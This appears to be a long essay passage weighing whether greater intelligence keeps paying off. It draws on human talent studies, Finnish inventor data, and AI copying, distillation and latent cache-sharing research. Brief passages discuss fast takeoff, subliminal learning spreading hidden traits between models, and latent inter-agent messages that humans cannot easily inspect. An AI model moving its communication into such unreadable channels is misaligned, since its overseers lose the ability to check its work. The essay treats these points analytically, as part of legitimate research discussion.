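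Yudkowsky argues that being able to compute something is different from understanding it. He imagines a person who cannot learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If this person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because their brain, unlike the tape, would contain no usable concepts for it. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse, like most complex systems, would also be universal in this sense.

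The simulation would also be impractically slow. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that a brain has 100 trillion connections, each active about a hundred times a second. If the person simulated one activation per second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought would take more than 300 million years.

A participant in the discussion of Deutsch gave a more familiar example. They can use group theory, a branch of algebra, to understand semiconductors. In kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but without knowing why, and they couldn't have worked out a step they had forgotten.

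A reader of Egan's interview made a related point about two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same hardware, Rybka was about 400 Elo points stronger, enough to win about ten of every eleven points between them. The hardware could run either program, so we can't infer how well a program plays from the universality of its hardware.

### How Deutsch could answer

Deutsch can reply that he never equated computing with understanding. In his account, people learn by guessing at explanations, criticising their guesses and forming new concepts when the old ones fail. So the person who couldn't learn linear algebra wouldn't need to simulate von Neumann. They could keep acquiring the ideas they lacked until they had their own concepts of vectors and matrices, which von Neumann also had to learn.

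This reply requires that nearly everyone could learn such subjects. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Patel challenged that by citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that so many people can't all have defective brains, so the obstacle must be their "software", meaning their existing ideas, interests and culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak, because they had to emigrate.

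Patel also mentioned identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some unmeasured trait that twins share, such as their appearance, and that this treatment might affect their scores. That is possible, but he couldn't say what the trait was, and it would have to influence parents in similar ways in different homes. His inference from the survey is also hasty. People differ in height without having defective skeletons, and their brains could likewise differ without being defective. His claim that people may be able to change a difference even if it is genetic is more convincing.

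Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, chimpanzees have long had adequate hardware but gained little from it. The important difference between the species would then be in their software, which can vary in quality. Deutsch thinks minds become universal in a single jump, but in his book he only tentatively assumes that there are no intermediate levels.

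### What universality would leave to gain

Even if Deutsch is right about universality, minds could still gain speed and memory. If one mind needs 30 years to work out a theory, a mind a thousand times faster needs 11 days. Deutsch isn't worried by this, because he expects people to use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. But someone who thinks faster can learn and invent more in a lifetime, which is a gain in individual ability. Minds could therefore make a second leap in what they achieve, even if universality rules out one in what they can understand.

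Memory is also hard to separate from understanding. Another reader of Egan's interview objected that people can grasp a complicated relationship only if they hold enough of its parts in mind at once, and that a notebook doesn't fully make up for limited working memory. If a few extra items of memory separate humans from apes, as Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest, then memory capacity, which Deutsch treats as a matter of degree, may explain much of the difference between the species.

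Yudkowsky considers the possibility that a greater capacity for understanding would be useless because human-level thinking is enough to understand every technology worth having. He admits that people seem able to grasp all the future technologies they can now imagine. This is weak evidence because people are unlikely to imagine a technology they couldn't grasp.

Deutsch also uses prehistory to argue that brains haven't been the main limit on progress. He thinks our ancestors had to understand skills such as making fire in order to copy them, because nobody can imitate a complicated new action without knowing what its parts are for. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years they improved almost nothing. He concludes that natural selection favoured brains that could preserve culture over brains that could innovate, and that early societies trained children not to deviate from tradition. Another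 possible explanation is that small groups lost skills about as fast as they gained them, and so would have made little progress even if they had welcomed new ideas.

### Talented children forty years on

Researchers can't easily test what people could understand in principle, but they can measure what people with access to similar schools and libraries go on to achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the United States in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Members of four of the groups took the SAT, a university entrance exam, at about age 12 or 13. Many of them would have scored close to full marks on an ordinary test for their age, so the researchers needed a harder exam to tell them apart.

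Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 per cent for 20 years. Even within this group, higher early scores predicted greater success, measured by doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities. In an earlier ten-year follow-up, Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters on 37 educational measures, and the top quarter did significantly better on more than 90 per cent of them.

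Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared their achievements over the next 25 years. They conclude that differences in ability within the top 1 per cent remain important, and they call the apparent level beyond which ability stops mattering "the illusion of a threshold effect".

It is less clear how much extra ability adds. Among the first two groups in the study, 28 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women earned doctorates. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) looked at 259 people from a separate programme at Duke University who had IQs of at least 160, far above most of the top 1 per cent. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent held patents.

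But only 4.3 per cent of the Duke group had tenure at research-intensive universities, about the same as the 4.1 per cent that Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), reported for the less select groups at around age 50. The comparison is rough because the Duke group had had about ten fewer years to get tenure and the two programmes recruited differently. These measures also miss the largest differences, since a mathematician who solves a famous problem and one who never publishes again both count as having one doctorate.

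The children who scored highest may also have had more educated parents, better teachers or more interest in mathematics. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) dealt with part of this problem by comparing people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Those with higher early scores were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so extra years of study can't explain the whole difference. Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* explains that, besides observing the children, the project developed ways to help them learn faster. If the highest scorers received more of this help, it may explain some of their later success.

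Some of these achievements are also competitive. A university has a limited number of permanent posts, so an abler candidate who gets one displaces someone else without increasing the number of professors. Patents and articles are better evidence that ability increases what a society achieves, although an inventor may patent something only a month before a rival would have.

### Inventors in Finland

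In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues combined Finnish data on incomes and patents with IQ scores from the country's armed forces. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation their model explained in who became an inventor, and parents' education for 16 per cent. Parents' education was the most important factor in who became a doctor (40 per cent) or a lawyer (53 per cent).

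These are shares of what the model explained, which may be only a small part of the differences between people. Inventors are rare, and it is hard to predict who will become one. If a model explained only 2 per cent of the differences, a factor with a 66 per cent share would account for about 1.3 per cent of them.

The shares also depend heavily on what else the model includes. A preliminary version of the paper, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), attributed 81.7 per cent of the explained variation to people's own education and only 16.8 per cent to IQ. Abler children tend to stay in education longer, so a model that includes their education can count some of the effect of ability as an effect of education. Dividing the human-chimpanzee gap between brains and culture raises the same difficulty. More schooling can also raise IQ scores, as it did in Norway, so the scores don't measure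 ability separately from culture.

Family background matters too. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (2017) showed that people with richer fathers are more likely to become inventors in both Finland and the United States. *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), a later study of 1.45 million Finns by the same team, found that much of this connection disappeared after accounting for parents' education.

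Educated parents might have more inventive children simply because they pass on their own ability. To isolate the effect of a degree, *Parental Education and Invention* uses the parents' distance from the nearest university, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz. A working-paper version reports that a parent's master's degree greatly increased a child's chance of inventing something. But families who value education may choose to live near universities, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

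The Finnish results therefore partly support both sides. More able people seem to make better use of the knowledge around them, but many people who could have become inventors probably didn't, because of where they grew up. Neither result shows how much more people would invent if everyone's ability rose, because the researchers compared people competing in the same economy.

### Kasparov against the world

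A 1999 chess game set one exceptional player against a large group of the kind Muthukrishna and Henrich call a collective brain. World champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth strong player advised it. The team chose each move by majority vote, typically with about 5,000 people voting. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

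Yudkowsky thinks the World Team played chess far better than its best members could have alone. But it still lost to Kasparov, although its voters together had thousands of times as many brain cells as he did. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking inefficiently. They have to put their ideas into words, and most of the team lacked the skill to contribute much on any given move.

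However, Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game. Yudkowsky added this in a footnote and said it substantially weakened the evidence. Even without that advantage, one close game would be weak evidence of how often Kasparov would win.

The voting rule might also have mattered. Suppose the team is choosing between two moves by majority vote, and each of 5,000 voters independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better one. The team will almost certainly choose it. But if the better move is hard to recognise and each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of picking it, the team will almost certainly choose the worse one, even though about 2,250 voters are right. A team that let its strongest players decide, or gave their votes more weight, might do better with the same people. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so we can't use the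 game to separate individual ability from culture.

### Minds outside the human range

The talent studies and the Finnish data suggest that ability continues to matter among people who share a culture. But people vary too little in ability to show how far the trend would continue in much abler minds. Suppose achievement follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, at first growing by a steady percentage with each step in ability, then slowing as it nears a ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows 90 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling. If all human achievement lay below that point, comparing people would give us little idea of where the ceiling was, or whether there was one.

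IQ scores don't help, because they measure how someone ranks among other people, not what that person's mind can do. On the usual scale, about one person in 30,000 scores 160 or above. A score of 200 or above would be expected in about one person in 76 billion, which is about nine times the world's population.

Comparisons between people also can't measure the effect of anything that hardly varies between them. Nobody thinks a thousand times faster than average or has a brain ten times the usual size. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was less than twice the average size, but he achieved far more than twice as much as an average person, so other differences between brains must matter a great deal. Yudkowsky also notes that some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average without being superintelligent. But we can't infer from any of this what a much larger brain, or one with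 a different design, would achieve.

A mind outside the human range might not be better than people at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people at some tasks and falls far below them at others. Such a system has no single place on a scale from an average person to von Neumann, so nobody could predict its achievements just by extending that scale.

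## Minds that can be copied or share thoughts directly

Comparing people can't show what copying a mind would do, because nobody has ever copied a person. When Albert Einstein died, physicists lost everything he hadn't written down or taught, and each new student still needs years to learn what he published. But anyone who has a computer program's file can run a second copy containing all the same knowledge. If humans got most of their advantage over chimpanzees by sharing knowledge, AI systems that shared it far better might gain a similar advantage over humans, even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

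### One per cent over the threshold

In an imaginary debate written by Yudkowsky, one speaker argues that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and can't cross it again. The other answers that humans may be more like "1% over the threshold" than 99%. Unlike people, AI systems might be able to hand over a complete skill and turn one Einstein into thousands of telepathic ones, who could exchange skills and thoughts without putting them into words.

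People leave much of what others have worked out unused. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* gives an example from AI research. In 2000 a paper in *Nature* explained the benefits of a simple rule for artificial neurons, which replaces any negative input with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. AI researchers could all have read the paper, but according to the commenter they ignored the rule for about a decade, rediscovered it between 2009 and 2011, and had adopted it almost everywhere by 2015. The commenter thinks an AI could make rapid progress just by trying forgotten ideas from old papers.

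A defender of the one-time gain can still reply that the first 1 per cent of cumulation brought most of the benefit. In the earlier formula, 1 + c(N − 1) for N minds with cumulation c, raising c from 0 to 1 per cent multiplies the result for a hundred million minds by about a million, while raising it from 1 to 100 per cent multiplies the result by only about 100.

But this example holds the population at a hundred million, and copying would increase it. A million copies that shared everything could draw on a million units of work, the same as a hundred million people with cumulation of 1 per cent. On the same assumption, 100,000 perfect copies would match the world's ten million or so researchers, and 83 million would match everyone alive. Nobody has measured human cumulation, and if it were 10 per cent, it would take ten times as many copies to match the same number of people. Cheap copying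 would still matter, because the main limit on the number of copies would be the hardware and electricity needed to run them.

Perfect sharing would raise cumulation to its maximum of 100 per cent, so AI systems could gain from it only once. They could keep gaining by adding copies, as long as somebody kept building computers. Sharing and copying could therefore produce a second great leap without any single mind thinking better. Such a leap would refute the idea that all the large gains are over, but it wouldn't show that better cognition keeps producing gains.

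Yudkowsky also points out that the example would poorly model a uranium pile with impurities that absorb neutrons, where small improvements make little difference until the reaction can sustain itself. If knowledge behaves similarly, as in the retention model, the first 1 per cent might be worth very little and a later 1 per cent a great deal.

### What ability adds when minds share more

The formula also treats all minds as equally able. To include ability, we can multiply the whole expression by a, the amount of useful work that one mind does in a given time:

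a × [1 + c(N − 1)]

Doubling a then doubles the total whatever the value of c. In this model, better cognition brings the same proportional gain to hermits who share nothing and to telepaths who share everything. So the importance of sharing in the human past is not evidence that ability adds little. Someone who thinks human intelligence gained only once, from language and culture, would need a separate reason to believe that ability adds little.

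Greater ability might also increase cumulation, because a better mind understands more of what others have found. The table shows both cases for a hundred million minds.

| Cumulation at the start | Work one mind can draw on | If ability doubles | If ability and cumulation both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| 100% | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million (cumulation can't rise) |

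If people share about 1 per cent of what they know, greater ability could help them in two ways, by improving their own work and by letting them use more of everyone else's. Minds that already shared everything would get only the first benefit.

Multiplying by ability is an assumption that won't hold for every task. It fails in Henrich's example of the Geniuses and the Butterflies, where a single easy invention reached nearly everyone who had ten friends.

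### If culture made the difference

The reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* who brought up copying whole minds thought that AI's advantage would be larger if language explained humans' advantage. Training a student to the level of an unusually accomplished teacher is notoriously hard, and copying the teacher would avoid the problem. The reader also imagined merging two minds, or parts of them, to avoid the misunderstandings that make communication difficult. Although software can't automatically be merged the way it can be copied, the reader expected merging to be far easier for AI systems than for people.

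The reader also argued from evolution that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because a slowly improving species will take over the world as soon as it is barely able to. This is a good reason to think that communication can get much better than human language, but it doesn't establish how much the improvement would be worth, which is what the two speakers in Yudkowsky's debate disagree about.

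The post's author accepted the points about copying and merging but distinguished two kinds of takeoff. In one, an AI keeps improving its own reasoning until humans can't understand it. In the other, "economic growth suddenly goes up by a lot". The author thought the known advantages of software, such as speed and copying, were all compatible with the second kind. People could also try to make each system safe before letting it work with others, and shape the group's later behaviour through its starting conditions, as institutions shape a country.

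Another commenter doubted that the distinction would hold for large enough numbers, and thought that a genius copied onto 10,000 processors, and running 10,000 times faster on each, would in effect be a god. Each copy would experience about 27 years in a day, and together they would do a hundred million years of thinking in a year. But a week-long experiment would still take a week, which would feel to them like 190 years, so they would probably make much faster progress in mathematics than in medicine.

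*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another online post, points out that leopards kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are cleverer. Greater intelligence doesn't usually let one animal dominate another, so the author suspects that humans differ from other animals in kind, most likely because they accumulate knowledge. A commenter listed reasons why AI might differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. An AI that was expert in every field could also apply a new result everywhere at once, instead of waiting decades for it to spread.

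The author agreed that AI would probably be much better at passing on knowledge but, like Barnett, doubted that this would matter as much as being able to pass it on at all. Another commenter thought AI could differ from humans only in speed, though speed alone can leave others far behind. One participant imagined being awake for one day a month while everyone else carried on as normal, and expected to be overwhelmed by the changes after only a few such days.

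### Copying, averaging and distilling

AI systems already do some of what these commenters imagined. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Copying the weights copies all the network's skills at once.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, contrasts this with what he calls mortal computation. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of its hardware and dies with it. A younger brain can acquire some of that knowledge only by learning to imitate what the older one does, which is "slow and painful". Thousands of digital copies can instead learn together. Each studies different data and calculates a change to its weights, and then all of them apply the average change. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands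 of times more than any one person.

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies of an AI with a trillion connections would share about a trillion bits in each exchange. At 40 bits a second, a typical estimate for speech, a person would have to talk nonstop for nearly 800 years to send as much.

The copies will learn less than the trillion bits they exchange, though, because many of their changes will be similar and some will be noise. Averaging can also dilute what only one copy has discovered. If one copy in a thousand sees an unusual example and the others have no reason to change the same weights, the average change is a thousandth of the change that copy computed. Developers can compensate by taking larger steps, but that also amplifies the noise.

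Averaging also requires copies that are still nearly identical, so that each weight does the same job in all of them. Two networks trained separately may store the same information in different places, so averaging their weights would combine unrelated values. Developers mostly use this kind of sharing during training. As Kulveit's example of GPT-4 showed, what a chatbot learns in one conversation may not be available to it in the next.

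Networks that aren't copies can learn from one another through distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a single "student" network to reproduce the combined predictions of many "teacher" networks. If the teachers give a handwritten 2 a 9 per cent chance of being a 3 but almost no chance of being a 4, the student learns which digits look alike as well as the right answer. The method significantly improved a speech-recognition system already in heavy commercial use.

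This is probably the closest that established AI methods come to merging minds, since one network ends up with much of what a whole group had learned. But the student still has to be trained, as a human student does, and it learns only what its teachers' answers to the training examples reveal. It may miss a skill that those examples didn't require.

A language model trained on another model's output sometimes picks up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that one such model answered "Purrfect! Cats,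 of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues saw no such effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the general-purpose models that developers then train further. A likely reason is that two models with the same starting weights store information in the same places, so imitating the teacher on any task moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. If this is right, other kinds of training may not pass on traits in the same way. But Cloud's team found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for customers.

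### Exchanging internal states

Telepathic minds would also need to share passing thoughts. Researchers have tried to give language models this ability by letting one model use another's key-value cache. As a model reads, it stores numbers in this cache for each word or part of a word, and it uses them when it writes. The cache contains much of what the model worked out while reading, including things it might leave out of a text message. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that such internal messages can carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information as text.

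The measured gains are much smaller than that. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small extra network to convert one model's cache into a form that a second model could use, and to combine it with the second model's own cache. The receiving model had 0.6 billion weights. The table gives its average score on four multiple-choice tests when its partner was a different model of about the same size.

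| What the receiver had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No partner | 37.0% |
| No partner, but extra training | 41.5% |
| Text from a different model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Cache from a different model | 48.0% |

Sharing caches with a different model raised the score by 11 points, but extra training without a partner accounts for about 4.6 of them. The comparison with text is also somewhat unfair, because the models that communicated by text received no extra training. The clearest advantage was speed. On one test, exchanging caches took 0.45 seconds per question, compared with about 1.6 seconds for text.

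Later work found that some models can share caches without training. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, mixed the caches of two models from the same family, one with 8 billion weights and one with 4 billion. When the smaller model received the larger one's cache, its score on a test of elementary science rose from 78 to 86.6 per cent. That was higher than the larger model scored alone (85) and higher than the smaller model scored with a written hint from the larger one (83.8). Khare tried nine mixing proportions and reported the best for each test, which probably exaggerates the gain a little. When the larger model received the smaller one's cache, the gains were small, and written hints worked better on all four tests.

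Khare's models began answering up to 12 times sooner when they shared a cache than when they exchanged text. But on a test with this speedup, the time to finish the answer fell only from 3.9 seconds to 2.6, because the receiving model still had to write the answer one piece at a time.

A higher score doesn't prove that one model understood another's thoughts, since the extra cache might help more generally. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiving model the cache from a different question. They began with LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of a model pass on their whole caches. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS and claims that it is consistently more accurate than a comparable system using text, by an average of 2.8 per cent.

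On school mathematics problems, one model got 93.68 per cent right whether the cache came from the same problem or a different one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiving model needed a normal cache to work properly, but it made little or no use of its partner's reasoning about the particular question.

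The result was very different when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues invented lists of four names, each paired with a nonsense word, and showed them only to the sender. The receiver then had to identify the name that went with a given word. They tested LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache, and KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache.

| System | Correct list | Irrelevant list | List from another question |
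|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (whole cache, same model) | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache (different models) | 23% | 21% | 23% |

LatentMAS passed the facts on perfectly. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so KVComm passed on a little and Cache-to-Cache passed on nothing that the test could detect. Cache-to-Cache was at a disadvantage because its designers trained it for cases where both models read the same text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a different trained converter, which beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons where the receiver hadn't seen the sender's material. So private information can pass between different models, but how well depends heavily on the method.

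Zhang and Emu also audited LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) and concluded that accuracy alone can't show what an internal message contributes. A partner's thoughts are little help to a mind that can already solve the problem, but they could help much more in research, where each scientist has results the others haven't seen.

It isn't clear that sharing thoughts directly works better than using words. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, cite a controlled study in which internal messages matched text but never did better. In their own experiments, a model that added a sender's cache to its own did about as well as one that read the original document. The cache communicated the content well, but sharing it was no better than sharing the document.

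These tests may be too easy to show what telepathy could add. Answering a question with four options takes only two bits of information, which a hint of a sentence or two can easily carry. The models were also small. Those that Fu, Khare and Cheng used had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. A better test would be a long research project, in which much of what an expert knows is hard to put into words.

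A cache also holds a model's interpretation of a particular text, while the model's skills are mostly in its weights. Sharing a cache is therefore closer to sharing notes and impressions than to Yudkowsky's idea of transferring a complete skill. Copying weights transfers skills completely, but it replaces the receiver's mind instead of adding to it.

*Beyond tokens* says the one decisive advantage of ordinary language is that people can read it, so they can check a written message without the special tools they need to interpret an internal one. The survey reports that the field has settled on text wherever people need to supervise the work, and on internal messages for communication between agents.

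### Copies that think alike

Copies of a mind begin with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so a thousand copies of Einstein might all make the same mistake. Einstein never accepted that quantum mechanics was complete, and a physics department staffed entirely by his copies might have neglected it. The formula for shared work therefore overstates what copies can achieve if it counts each copy's work as new.

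Averaging several people's estimates of the same thing improves accuracy less when their errors are positively correlated. Under the standard formula, if the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of n people's estimates is as accurate as the average from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) people whose errors are unrelated.

| Copies | Worth, if errors correlate at 0.01 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
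| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

When a million copies judge whether a theory is true, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors makes them no more reliable together than ten independent thinkers. The correlation matters much less if the copies divide up the work. A million copies that each check a different chemical for medical uses would still check a million chemicals, although they might all overlook the same kind of clue.

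The only direct evidence here on whether a copy is a less useful partner comes from Fu and colleagues. Their receiver scored 48.0 per cent with a different model's cache and 46.4 per cent with a cache from a copy of itself. The difference is small but consistent across all four tests, and the different model had slightly fewer weights than the receiver. Fu and colleagues also found that different models with similar overall scores often get different questions right, so a partner can supply what the receiver lacks. But using the copy's cache beat extra training alone by almost five points, so a second pass by the same model may also be useful.

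Close connection can also spread errors. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a list from another question, it chose the answer that fitted the wrong list about 64 per cent of the time, which is why the score in the table fell to 11 per cent, well below chance. A person who hears a colleague's mistaken idea can consider it before accepting it. Henrich's doubts about perfect copying also apply here, because copies that never vary can't produce improvements by accident.

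Developers can make copies less alike by giving them different data, instructions or further training. But most direct methods of sharing work best between similar minds. Averaging requires nearly identical weights, and subliminal learning seems to require a common starting point. Khare's method of mixing caches works only if the two caches have the same dimensions. Deng and colleagues trained one adapter that could read caches from several models, including some not used in its training, but only when those models' internal states were close to the receiver's own. Every method they tried for sharing between two unrelated model families failed.

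The trained converter in *See What I See, Know What I Think* worked between two families, so this barrier isn't absolute. Still, a group of AI systems may have to give up some ease of sharing so that its members differ enough to have more worth sharing. Ordinary language is slow and loses detail, but it works between people with different brains and opposite opinions, and between unrelated AI systems. Another compromise is to let different systems learn separately and then distil what they know into one, as Hinton and colleagues did in 2015. Developers could then copy that system, although the copies would all think alike until they learned something new.

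## What AI systems trained on human knowledge show

A language model learns from a large part of what people have written before it exchanges anything with another model. Its developers can improve it while the stock of human knowledge stays roughly the same, to see whether it achieves more. Nobody can run that test on people, because their brains differ too little.

If the large gain from language and culture came only once, AI should improve quickly while it catches up with what people know, and more slowly once it has to find things out for itself. If the gains are repeatable, better systems should keep achieving more, including things no person has managed. Even superhuman test scores fit both views, because a system might outscore everyone just by holding more human knowledge than any person could. A second leap in achievement as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans would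 contradict the one-time view.

### A better reader in the same library

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that mostly meant nothing. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law, history and programming. Both learned from human writing, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed doubles effective compute.

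Like Kanzi the bonobo, GPT-2 had access to far more human knowledge than it could take in, which is good evidence that absorbing a culture takes ability. But people who think human intelligence gained only once from language and culture also expect progress like that from GPT-2 to GPT-4 while AI catches up. GPT-4 almost certainly had more text to learn from, too.

Scores have kept rising since then. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, an average of about ten points a year. Epoch found that the pace nearly doubled during 2024.

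High scores mostly show that AI can match experts on questions whose answers somebody already knows. In some cases, AI has also added to knowledge. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

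One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A well-known method from 1969 needs 49.

Such a result is better evidence than an exam score, because the models can't simply have copied the answer from existing human writing. But saving one multiplication out of 49 is a small variation on known work. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because checking a result doesn't require an experiment.

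### What a point is worth

AI systems can score much higher on tests of ability without people achieving much more with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Test scores rose steeply over the same period. Firms may be slow to adopt new tools. AI may also be improving mainly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less at the broader work that most of the economy depends on.

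The index also has no natural unit. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch imply that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, and that this has held over a very wide range. That would be a poor return if every 15 points were equally useful, but a good one if each made AI ten times as useful as before.

A developer can use extra computing power either to train a better system or to run more copies of the existing one, and this trade-off gives a rough way to value a point of ability. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, based on a 2023 study of the trade-off, imply that one point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies, so 15 points would be worth roughly ten to ninety times as many.

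This estimate is about the closest anyone has come to measuring returns to cognition in AI, and the returns look large. Cunningham and colleagues caution, though, that it is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Extra copies also tend to repeat one another's mistakes, so the exchange rate may be high because another copy adds little rather than because another point of ability adds a lot.

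### Compute, data and methods

Even a reliable measure of the gains wouldn't show what produced them. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that developers were using 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and improvements made after the main training contributed perhaps another factor of three. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 40 each year.

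These three contributions are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others suggesting that better methods reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 a year in large models, compared with 1.5 in small ones. If so, some of the progress credited to methods happened only because developers also had more computing power. The contributions of brains and language are similarly hard to separate, since each made the other more valuable.

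AI companies also use computing power to search for new methods. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. Meanwhile, the leading companies' staff, the world's supply of AI chips and the efficiency of algorithms each grew by a factor of about 2 to 3.5 each year. Because these all grew at the same time, we can't tell from the historical record which mattered most. The contribution of data is even harder to assess, because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it.

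The cause of an AI system's improvement matters because different causes support different views. A better learning method applied to the same text is clearly better cognition. Extra training text written by human experts adds to the knowledge the system inherits from people. More computing power is closer to a larger brain, which may be useful only with more text to learn from.

### Research without a known answer

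In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for the conference.

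They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, surveying the literature, repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The two agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments that could not have settled the matter. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished drafts, never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their money unspent.

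Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools, and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results describe the systems of mid-2026 and don't set a limit on later ones.

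The agents' lack of good judgement is more relevant to the returns to cognition than their grades are. They could read almost anything on the web, so they probably weren't short of written knowledge. If they lacked judgement because they think less well than a good researcher, better cognition would bring a large gain here. But researchers also learn judgement from their supervisors over many years, and little of it gets into print, so the agents may instead have been missing a largely unwritten part of human culture.

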